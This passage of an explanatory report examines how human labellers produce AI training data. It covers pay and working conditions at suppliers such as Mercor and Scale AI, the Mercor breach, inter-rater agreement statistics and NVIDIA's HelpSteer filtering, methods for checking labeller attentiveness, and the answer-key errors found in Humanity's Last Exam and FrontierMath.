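| Simple tasks | 12–25 | Mercor's summary |
| Average AI trainer | 31 | Mercor's summary |
| Lawyers | 60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Finance specialists | 60–180 | Mercor's advertisements |
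| Doctors | 110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Average at Mercor | 111 | Mercor's website |

A few people earn much more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates. Others earn much less than the advertised rate. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported on a company that promised Swedish-speaking labellers 26 euros an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as 3 euros. Hourly rates also leave out time spent waiting for tasks.

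Foody says that demand for experts is three to four times what Mercor can supply, yet many workers say they get too little work. Both can be true, because a shortage of one kind of specialist doesn't help someone on a crowded project. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria saw the workforce on her project triple. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only three hours in total over her last two weeks.

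### How working conditions can affect labels

Almost every worker Dzieza interviewed said that requirements grew as projects went on, while the time allowed and the pay shrank. One retail specialist had to write stumpers in 8 hours each, then 5, then 3.5. She turned off Insightful, the program that monitored her computer, and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so they would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the text sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

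All data companies forbid this because they sell human expertise. Dzieza mentions the danger of model collapse, in which models deteriorate when trained on other models' output. That danger depends on how developers select and check the output, as Skywork AI's success with silver labels suggests. A clearer problem is that secret chatbot use puts the data in the wrong tier. If a chatbot suggests the question, the answer and the rubric, and the reviewer consults the same chatbot, the client pays for the judgment of two people but may receive only the chatbot's.

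Time limits can also distort the record of how long good work takes. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris read his instructions with Insightful switched off so that he would appear to work faster. When he ran over the limit, he stopped the timer and continued unpaid. He had seen colleagues mention on Slack that they had run over, then disappear from the project by the next day. His extra hours may have protected the quality of his answers, but managers would have seen a task that fitted the limit and had less reason to extend it.

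On Victoria's project, the supplier withheld pay for tasks that ran over time. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Under these conditions, two careful people can grade the same answer by different rules, and someone who later reads the data may mistake their differing grades for a difference of opinion.

The timing of work also rewards speed. Managers on one of Katya's projects announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers dropped everything to claim them before they ran out. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a worker who wondered how long the tasks announced at seven in the evening would last: "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." Projects can also end suddenly. Katya's first one stopped two days after she started, and a consultant for Yandex, the Russian search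 company, told Bianet that his team of 30 was dismissed by email after two years. When a supplier breaks up an experienced team, its next project has to start with people who don't yet share an understanding of the rules.

All of this is testimony, mostly from people who asked for anonymity because they feared losing work. It establishes that some workers used chatbots, hurried or worked unpaid, but not how many did so or how many labels were wrong. People with grievances may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Bianet cites research led from Utrecht University that links unpredictable online work to distress and burnout, but that research mostly covers low-paid crowd work and doesn't measure label accuracy. A supplier could test whether shorter time limits reduce accuracy by having independent experts re-mark tasks from before and after a cut in the limit, without telling them which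 were which.

The suppliers defend their monitoring as necessary to record hours accurately and catch cheating. Their accusations can be wrong. One worker wrote on the review site Trustpilot that a platform had closed their account over alleged cheating, which the worker denies, and left 3,000 dollars of work unpaid. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about monitoring and identity checks on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. Regulators have not yet found any wrongdoing. In April, Scale AI had agreed to pay 12.5 million dollars to settle claims about unpaid waiting time, workers' employment status, screen monitoring and exposure to disturbing material. Surge AI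 faces similar claims over wages and employment status.

### The Mercor breach

A supplier that works for several developers holds material from all of them, as well as personal data about its workers. In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that investigators linked the attack on the tool to a group named TeamPCP. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility for the breach at Mercor and posted samples, including Slack data, support tickets and two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. 硅星人Pro puts the total stolen at four terabytes.

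Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to people who spoke to WIRED, and other large developers began to review theirs. Meta's pause was still in force in July, when Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the breach had cost Mercor the client. Workers filed class-action lawsuits over exposed interview recordings, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers. Mercor replied that it was one of thousands of companies affected, that it had acted promptly to contain the incident, and that outside experts were investigating. Its spokesperson would not say whether anyone had accessed or misused client or contractor data.

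It is therefore unclear whether developers' answer keys or rubrics leaked. If they did, a competitor could learn which skills a developer was training, and leaked test questions could end up in another model's training data. Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its annualised revenue passed 2 billion dollars in June, and investors doubled its valuation in November.

### What developers disclose

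Workers usually know a project only by its code name and the developer only as "the client". Their contracts forbid them to tell even their colleagues if they discover who the client is. One man Dzieza interviewed marks the start and end of speech in recordings, to the millisecond. He guesses that he is helping a chatbot converse more naturally, but nobody has told him. This secrecy can affect the labels, because a worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task can't judge which details matter when the instructions are unclear.

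Suppliers do name clients when they advertise. Scale AI's job posting *SACC DC 2026* lists Meta, Cisco and the Mayo Clinic among the organisations the company works with. Such a list doesn't show which models a supplier's datasets were used for.

The InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers give some figures on the labelling. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 paper names both vendors, so readers can compare the habits of the two vendors' labellers. NVIDIA also released the comparisons, so outsiders can re-label a sample and check its quality.

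## What agreement between labellers shows

Anyone who re-labels a sample of released data can check how often the new labels match the old ones. Developers make the same check while they collect data, because it is inexpensive and doesn't require knowing the right answer. Two labels may match because of shared judgement, shared instructions, a shared mistake or luck, and statistical methods can correct only for luck.

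### Correcting for chance

Suppose two labellers compare the same 100 pairs of outputs. Both choose A in 45 pairs and both choose B in 35. They disagree on the other 20, with each labeller choosing A in 10. They agree 80 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement would occur even if they never read the outputs. Each labeller chooses A 55 times. Two people who chose A at random at that rate would both pick A in about 30 per cent of pairs and both pick B in about 20 per cent, so they would agree 50.5 per cent of the time.

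Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how far agreement rises above chance as a share of the most it could rise:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.60$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose the two labellers now mark outputs as harmless or harmful, and each marks 95 of 100 as harmless. If they agree on 91 harmless outputs and 1 harmful one, their agreement is 92 per cent. Chance alone would give 90.5 per cent, so kappa is only 0.16. They disagree on 8 of the 9 outputs that at least one of them marked as harmful, and these are the outputs the developer most needs to identify.

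When labellers compare two responses, A and B, they usually choose each about equally often, so chance agreement is near 50 per cent. The 72.6 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would then give a kappa of about 0.45.

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. On a scale from 0 to 4, however, scores of 3 and 4 are much closer than scores of 0 and 4. Quadratic weighted kappa allows for this by squaring the distance between two ratings, so the first disagreement counts as 1 and the second as 16:

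$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance observed}}{\text{average squared distance expected by chance}}$$

If two labellers' ratings differ by an average squared distance of 0.5, and random pairing of the same ratings would give 2.5, weighted kappa is 0.8. Kappa depends on both how much the labellers differ and how widely their ratings are spread. When almost every output gets a similar score, random pairing also gives a small distance, so even minor disagreements produce a low kappa.

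### How NVIDIA raised agreement

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected ratings for about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. About 1,000 labellers in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. NVIDIA removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because it didn't expect these labellers to judge them well. At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart, two more people rated it.

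Agreement was low at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as a prompt with unclear instructions. When an answer had more than three ratings, they kept the three that agreed most. At least two people reviewed each rating, and Scale AI removed the work of labellers who consistently disagreed with others or whom it considered untrustworthy. After these changes, kappa for helpfulness was 0.706. Finally, NVIDIA dropped every prompt where the helpfulness ratings for either answer still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10 per cent of the samples and raised kappa to 0.791. In total, NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of all ratings.

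| Quality rated | Initial ratings | After clarification, review and removal of outliers | After dropping samples with wide disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The last step changed no ratings, so selection alone explains the rise from 0.706 to 0.791. The earlier, larger rise is harder to interpret. Clearer guidelines and human review may have corrected real mistakes, but removing outliers would have raised kappa even if every outlier had been right. The low figures for coherence may partly reflect the narrow spread of scores, since answers averaged 3.6 out of 4.

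NVIDIA used a similar procedure for HelpSteer3-Preference, with over 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions and the stricter entry requirements for specialists. Three to five people compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, and labellers had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. NVIDIA dropped a sample if anyone marked both answers as invalid. For each remaining sample, it kept the three closest ratings, dropped the sample if those were more than 2 points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to get the final label.

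The resulting weighted kappa was 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. This figure covers only the ratings that NVIDIA kept.

Suppose five labellers rate a pair of answers −2, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The average squared distance between two ratings is 6. NVIDIA's procedure keeps the three 2s, which reduces the distance to 0. This doesn't make any of the remaining labels truer, but it does raise the combined label, which is the average rating, from 1 to 2. The labeller who chose −2 may have clicked the wrong button, in which case the procedure removed a mistake. But if she was the only one who noticed that the second answer recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, it removed the only correct rating.

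The same procedure can hide an almost even split. If three people rate a pair −2 and two rate it 2, NVIDIA keeps the three matching ratings and records what looks like unanimous agreement. The rule against wide disagreement can only remove pairs with three or four valid ratings. When a pair has five, at least three must favour the same answer, and ratings on the same side of the scale are at most 2 points apart.

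### Firm ratings and close ratings

In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was between 0.894 and 0.897 for Scale AI's general, science and code questions, and 0.857 for Translated's multilingual ones. The lower kappa may reflect a narrower spread of ratings rather than less consistent labellers. Translated's combined ratings were mostly near a tie, whereas Scale AI's clustered around −2 and 2, and a narrower spread lowers kappa even when labellers disagree by the same amount. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that the two groups disagreed by nearly the same amount, with an average squared distance between labellers of about 0.83 for the multilingual questions and 0.87 for the general ones.

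Wang and colleagues suggested that the difference in firmness came from either Scale AI's training of its labellers or easier multilingual prompts. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when users may have asked simpler questions because they expected less. But the code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's labellers rated those answers firmly. This favours the first explanation, although good and bad answers may be easier to tell apart in programming tasks. A developer could settle the question by giving both companies the same pairs to rate.

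Agreement can be much lower when researchers don't filter the ratings. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowd workers assessed 900 responses about five times each. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320, while agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average was 0.583. The researchers took this as support for using o3 as a judge, but wrote that crowd workers are not a source of ground truth on this subject. If so, matching their average shows that o3 can predict the workers' views, but its accuracy needs separate evidence. The researchers also read some of the disagreements and tended to agree with o3's assessments.

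### Questions with known answers

Some developers test labellers by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, often called golden questions. A simple model shows which questions work best. Let $p$ be the share of attentive people who would choose A, and let $\eta$ be the share of cases in which a particular labeller pays attention. If she guesses in the other cases, the probability that she chooses A is:

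$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a labeller pays attention 80 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses between two answers, A and B. On a question that every attentive person answers with A, she chooses A 90 per cent of the time. She has a 12 per cent chance of answering all 20 such questions correctly, whereas a fully attentive labeller would always do so. On a question that splits attentive people 60 to 40 in favour of A, she chooses A 58 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a fully attentive labeller. A developer would need a very large number of these questions to tell the two labellers apart.

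In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend questions with very certain answers. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, or labellers may concentrate only when they recognise a test. To find candidates, the team selected the pairs for which a reward model's predicted preference was furthest from 50 per cent. When they took the tenth of pairs the model was most certain about, it matched the human label over 90 per cent of the time on most of six public datasets. Experts can then remove doubtful pairs.

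The team tested this with 90 labellers on the crowd-work platform Prolific. Some golden questions were realistic pairs, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Labellers who answered every golden question correctly were also more accurate on the rest of the task. The gap was wider with the realistic questions, so these were better at identifying careful labellers. They may be less useful for finding labellers who can judge difficult cases, since the method chooses easy ones. If the reward model is confidently wrong and the expert reviewer misses the error, a labeller who gives the right answer will fail the question.

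The company can also pay everyone a base wage and give a bonus to those who pass the test. If labellers' effort never changed, wrong decisions about the bonus would quickly become very rare as the company added golden questions. But a labeller who is sure to pass has a reason to reduce her effort until her work is only just good enough. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, uncertainty about who gets the bonus then falls much more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ questions. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because labellers may find ways to cheat a test with too few.

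### Estimating reliability without known answers

Developers can also ask an expert to check part of each labeller's work, but this takes many checks when preferences are close. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated the fewest checks needed to reliably distinguish fully attentive labellers from less attentive ones. For three of the four datasets, even an ideal test needed roughly 100 to 500 labels per person. If each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check several hundred of those. A company that could afford this could have the expert label the data instead, but it would then need a way to assess the expert.

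Their alternative is to show a labeller some of the same pairs twice and check whether she gives the same answer. In their model, the probability of a match is:

$$P(\text{match}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1 - \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much an attentive labeller changes her mind. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a labeller who is always attentive matches her earlier answer 95 per cent of the time. One who is attentive in 80 per cent of cases matches it 86 per cent of the time, and one who always guesses matches it half the time. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer, and it doesn't matter whether other people would disagree.

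The model assumes that careless labellers choose at random, but one who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time a question is repeated, without reading either answer. Repeated questions therefore measure consistency and can miss a systematic error.

Developers can also pay for consistency. Liu and colleagues compared a single bonus with pay that rises steadily with the match rate. In their model, the company's loss from not being able to observe effort directly shrinks faster with steadily rising pay as more pairs are repeated. Raising the number of repeated pairs from 100 to 400 cuts this loss to about 25 per cent of its earlier size with steadily rising pay, and to about 44 per cent with a single bonus.

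None of these checks works well for ordinary users, because a chatbot company doesn't control what they ask and can't make them answer twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless user will pick each about half the time. The formula is the same as for golden questions, but $p$ becomes $\mu$, the average share of cases where attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer.

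If $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62 per cent of the time, her estimated attentiveness is $(0.62 - 0.5)/(0.74 - 0.5)$, or 0.5. The company needs a separate estimate of $\mu$ because it can't work out both numbers from her choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive with a $\mu$ of 0.6, or attentive only a fifth of the time with a $\mu$ of 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ by asking engineers or language experts to label a few tens of comparisons. An algorithm then estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and uses this to refine the estimate for each person.

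Even with $\mu$ known, an estimate from one user's choices can be very imprecise. After 50 comparisons, the estimate of 0.5 in this example has a standard error of almost 0.3. A larger gap between the models makes the estimate more precise, but Cai and Li found that a very weak second model can make the data less useful for training.

In a test of the method, 400 simulated users made 50 choices each, and a reward model simulated an attentive user. In one comparison, a language model trained on the choices of the 80 per cent of users with the highest estimated attentiveness gave better answers than the original model 64 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a model trained on every user's choices. When both answers came from the same model, filtering the users made no difference, as the formula predicts.

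The simulated users behaved as the formula assumes, so these results don't show how well the method would work with real people. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers could look careless. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, though they suggest grouping users when it isn't.

### Three roles for a labeller

A developer who removes labellers for disagreeing has to assume that they should agree. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the labeller's role, which developers rarely spell out. He distinguishes three roles:

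- **Extension.** The labeller applies the designers' judgement to cases they don't have time to decide themselves. A suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?" If designers disagree with a label, they can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** The labeller helps the designers find something out. It may be a fact about the output, such as whether it is true, or a fact about the public, such as whether most people would find it offensive.
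- **Authority.** The labeller helps decide how the model should behave, as a member of a group that represents the public. Coyne compares this group to a small legislature, whose decisions give designers a reason to act even if they disagree.

Agreement between labellers is a reasonable test for extension. The designers' judgement is the target, so when two labellers disagree, at least one has probably misunderstood it. The designers can also label some examples themselves and compare their labels with the labellers', which would catch a misunderstanding that all the labellers share.

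Agreement can also be evidence of a fact if labellers make their mistakes independently. If five labellers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority answer is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same mistaken web page, their five labels provide no more evidence than one.

When the designers want to learn about public opinion, disagreement between labellers is part of what they are measuring. If 60 per cent of people find a joke offensive, a representative group should split about 60 to 40, and perfect agreement would suggest that the group was too narrow. Coyne recommends recording the percentage, because a yes-or-no label would lose the minority view. NVIDIA's practice of keeping the three closest ratings would be a poor choice here, since it could make this split look unanimous.

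Agreement also doesn't determine whether labellers have authority. A vote in a legislature is valid even if it is close, and removing the members who often lose would make the legislature less representative. Coyne argues that labellers gain authority only if the designers choose a random or representative group and accept its decisions; an individual crowd worker has no such authority.

### InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant

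Coyne sees InstructGPT mainly as a case of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and acknowledged that they were training the model to match their own preferences. They also tested whether applicants agreed with them about sensitive text and about which outputs were better, with a flexible cut-off of 75 per cent. They scored applicants' sample answers out of 7, with a flexible cut-off of 6.

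These were sound tests for finding people who would judge as the researchers did. They can't show that the public would judge the same way, because OpenAI had partly selected its labellers for agreement with its own staff. OpenAI also asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. Coyne argues that this question fits the evidence role better, and that a developer can weaken its data by selecting people for two roles at once.

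For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by contrast, Anthropic largely let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers identified about 20 workers who had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge answers well. They did not filter workers by agreement, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking.

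The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples. The two groups agreed on about 63 per cent of them, which the researchers called poor. This would be a bad result if the workers' job were to extend the researchers' judgement. Coyne sees the workers' role as providing evidence, in which case the figure shows only that the two groups often differed. If the aim was to learn what the public prefers, a small group of researchers is not a good standard for judging the workers, but the 20 or so workers who produced most of the data are hardly representative either.

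Some of the workers' choices were clearly mistaken. For example, they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to check many facts. Adding more workers wouldn't have solved this problem if none of them opened the links.

Coyne also criticises Anthropic for discussing hard cases with workers on Slack, which he thinks made their judgements less independent. The evidence for this is weak, because Anthropic describes the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems.

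Coyne's criticism of vague instructions is stronger. OpenAI asked labellers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and gave examples of each, but Coyne points out that labellers could still be unsure whose standard to apply. One might follow what she thinks is company policy, and another his own values. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why agreement is often low.

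Coyne recommends splitting labelling into separate questions and choosing a suitable check for each. A developer could ask specialists whether an answer is true and treat disagreement as a sign of error, then ask a representative group whether it is offensive and keep the full range of views. NVIDIA already scored correctness and helpfulness separately in HelpSteer2, but it used disagreement about helpfulness to decide which samples to drop. Choosing helpfulness over correctness may have made little difference, because the two scores had a correlation of 0.94.

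## What expert checking of answers establishes

Developers and test-makers usually ask subject experts to check whether an answer is true. One expert writes a question, an answer and a rationale, which is the worked solution. Other experts then comment on all three, or solve the question themselves and compare results. The organiser sends disputed items back for revision or drops them.

The best public evidence on the reliability of expert checking comes from benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare models, because anyone can re-check a published question. These findings don't give the error rate of developers' private training data, which could be higher if fewer people checked it, or lower if it contains more easy questions.

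### Solving a question and reviewing an answer

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two experts in the relevant field tried to solve each question before they saw the answer. Three skilled people from other fields also tried, with free use of the web. The experts agreed with the answer key about 65 per cent of the time, and the others did so 34 per cent of the time. A stricter subset of 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond, broadly consists of questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the others answered incorrectly.

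Requiring two experts to match the answer key is a strong check, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 four-choice questions have a wrong key, and each expert answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and spreads her mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. When the key is right, both experts match it 64 per cent of the time. When the key is wrong, an expert matches it only by making the same mistake, which happens about 7 per cent of the time, and both match it about 0.4 per cent of the time. The check would keep 576 sound questions and, on average, less than one faulty one.

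The same rule would discard 324 sound questions because an expert got them wrong. It also fails to catch a wrong answer key if both experts share the misconception behind it.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a lighter check on harder questions. Specialists around the world wrote the benchmark (HLE) for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and it has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. The organisers first gave each question to leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Several graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback on the remaining questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final versions. After release, the organisers invited the public to report problems.

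Reviewing a solution is much quicker than finding one, which matters when a benchmark covers dozens of subjects. But a reviewer given a plausible solution has to notice any errors in it. Suppose reviewers catch half of the 100 wrong answer keys in the example and reject no sound questions. They would keep 900 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, an error rate of about 5 per cent.

### Why hard question sets collect wrong keys

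HLE's first step, which removes questions that models can answer, also raises the proportion of wrong keys. Suppose, again for illustration, that experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them, or 5 per cent, have wrong keys. Models solve 760 of the 950 sound questions, or 80 per cent, so the organiser keeps only 190 of them. The organiser also keeps all 50 faulty questions, because the models appear to fail them when a right answer doesn't match the wrong key. About 21 per cent of the remaining 240 questions are therefore faulty.

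If $e$ is the share of submitted questions with wrong keys and $s$ is the share of sound questions that models solve, then:

$$\text{faulty share of the questions kept} = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

| Share of sound questions that models solve | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |

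The experts who write the questions are equally careful in every row, so the faulty share rises only because better models solve more of the sound questions, which are then removed. Testing each question on several models has a similar effect if the organiser removes every question that any of them can solve.

In practice, models sometimes make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. If they did so on 10 of the 50 faulty questions, the organiser would remove those too, and the faulty share would be 17 per cent instead of 21. Expert review after the filter can also help, but to bring the share back down to 5 per cent, reviewers would have to find 40 of the 50 faulty questions without rejecting any sound ones.

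Data suppliers apply much the same filter when a client pays only for "stumpers", so wrong keys can also collect in training data.

### Re-checking Humanity's Last Exam

Other researchers soon questioned HLE's answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an audit in which Andrew White of the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers likely wrong. Zhai's team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba then re-checked all 2,500 items.

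The expert reviewers judged the question, answer and rationale separately. A question had to be clear, consistent and complete enough to have a definite answer. The answer had to be correct for that question, including its units and format. The rationale had to be sound and lead to the answer. Separate judgements are useful because an expert can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, or reason correctly about a question that omits a necessary condition.

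In the first stage, outside specialists judged all three parts. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and their answers were compared with the key. Experts inside the project then reviewed the specialists' judgments and the model results. They accepted an item unchanged only if they found no problem with the question or the answer, and 668 items passed.

The second stage dealt with items that seemed repairable. Two independent teams of specialists each proposed changes to the question, then the solution, then the answer. They weren't allowed to change what the question was meant to test. Models could suggest further repairs, and the project's experts chose a version or combined several. This produced 1,143 repaired items.

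The other 689 items remained uncertain. In some cases the experts disagreed, and in others the answer depended on an unusual assumption or on knowledge the teams lacked. Zhai and colleagues published these items too, with a note on the kind of specialist each one needs.

Only 27 per cent of the items passed unchanged, but the other 73 per cent didn't necessarily have wrong answers. Some repairs changed only the rationale, which isn't used in scoring, and many of the uncertain items may be sound. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, because the team thought it could settle disputes most reliably in those fields.

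Among the mathematics items that failed the first stage, the checkers judged 60 per cent of the answers correct and 37 per cent wrong, so they were rarely undecided. In engineering and the humanities, they confirmed fewer than 30 per cent of the answers and left most of the rest uncertain. The low confirmation rate in these subjects may reflect the checkers' expertise more than the questions themselves.

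Some corrections are easy to accept. One question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The answer key located the damage in the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem. The experts changed this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates. In a mathematics question, the key gave a general formula that failed when the checkers worked out small cases. Anyone with the necessary mathematics can repeat that calculation without trusting either expert.

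Another correction is more debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts words and a second model accepts or rejects them, which speeds up text generation. The question was how often the second model would accept the drafts if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because hardware carries out the two steps differently, which introduces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which follows from the method's formula. The original answer is arguably right for a real computer, and the new one for the method in theory. As with the price of the carriage, the experts had to choose how to read the question before they could say which answer was correct.

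### What the repairs did to model scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original and corrected versions, using only questions without images. Accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the full set, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been faulty.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, corrected | Repaired items, original | Repaired items, corrected |
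|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of items with a fault that could affect scores. If only the repaired items changed the total, their share of the full set is the gain on the full set divided by the gain on the repaired items. That is 9.95 divided by 38.04, or 26 per cent, for GPT-5.2, and between 24 and 29 per cent for the other models. So about a quarter of the questions without images needed a change to the question or answer, and some of the uncertain items may need one too.

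Most models also did better on the repaired items than on the full corrected set. Grok 4.1, for example, answered 43 per cent of the repaired items correctly but only 29 per cent of the full set. The selection effect would produce this pattern if many of these items had seemed hard only because their keys were wrong. Models also helped to find and repair the faults, so the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, and the scores alone can't separate this bias from the selection effect.

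Faulty items also made models look more overconfident than they were. Phan and colleagues had found that models often answered HLE questions wrongly with high confidence. Zhai and colleagues measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On the repaired items, GPT-5.2's gap fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, so some of the apparent overconfidence was confidence in right answers that had been marked wrong.

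A model's low confidence can also help checkers find unclear questions, though it may only mean that a question is hard. After the team repaired faulty question wording, models' average confidence on those items rose by about 2 to 11 points.

### The FrontierMath correction

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, had a similar experience with FrontierMath. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems in this collection. Each problem typically takes a researcher several hours to solve, and some take days. The answers are usually large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing them.

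When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7 per cent of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The estimate covered hopelessly ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faults in the program that checks answers. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of the problems, but it assumed 10 per cent in its calculations to be cautious.

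The true figure was much higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of these flags were valid but wanted people to review them before it released new scores. A month later, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that it had addressed errors in 42 per cent of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

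The 7 and 42 per cent figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of error, because Epoch AI's change log doesn't divide the errors by type. Even so, the share of problems flagged as having fatal errors was nearly five times the first estimate. Epoch AI corrected or removed a larger share of the problems in the three lower tiers (43 per cent) than in Tier 4, the hardest (38 per cent).

Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that someone will quickly report a mistake in it. A reader recalls in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the first public example problem contained a meaningless formula, which apparently nobody had reported before. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the error, and Epoch AI's website now has a corrected version. Other readers may have guessed the intended formula or not worked through the problem closely enough to notice.

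Hidden errors can also mislead people about what models can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI combined more than 120 runs of various models on the lower tiers and found that together they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57 per cent. It estimated that further runs of the same models would not take this above 70 per cent. After allowing 10 per cent for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20 per cent were probably beyond those models.

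That conclusion depended heavily on the allowance for errors. Epoch AI tested its estimate by running GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and no answer matched the key. One would expect this result whether the problems were too hard for GPT-5 or the keys were wrong. The later correction affected 43 per cent of the problems in these tiers, more than enough to account for the 30 per cent that models seemed unable to solve. However, models had probably already solved some of the faulty problems, because a vaguely worded problem can still have the right key.

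Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The HLE corrections had much the same effect. No model overtook another, although GPT-5.2 narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's lead from 7.1 points to 4.9. A benchmark with many errors can therefore still show which of two models is better, while giving a poor idea of how much either can do.

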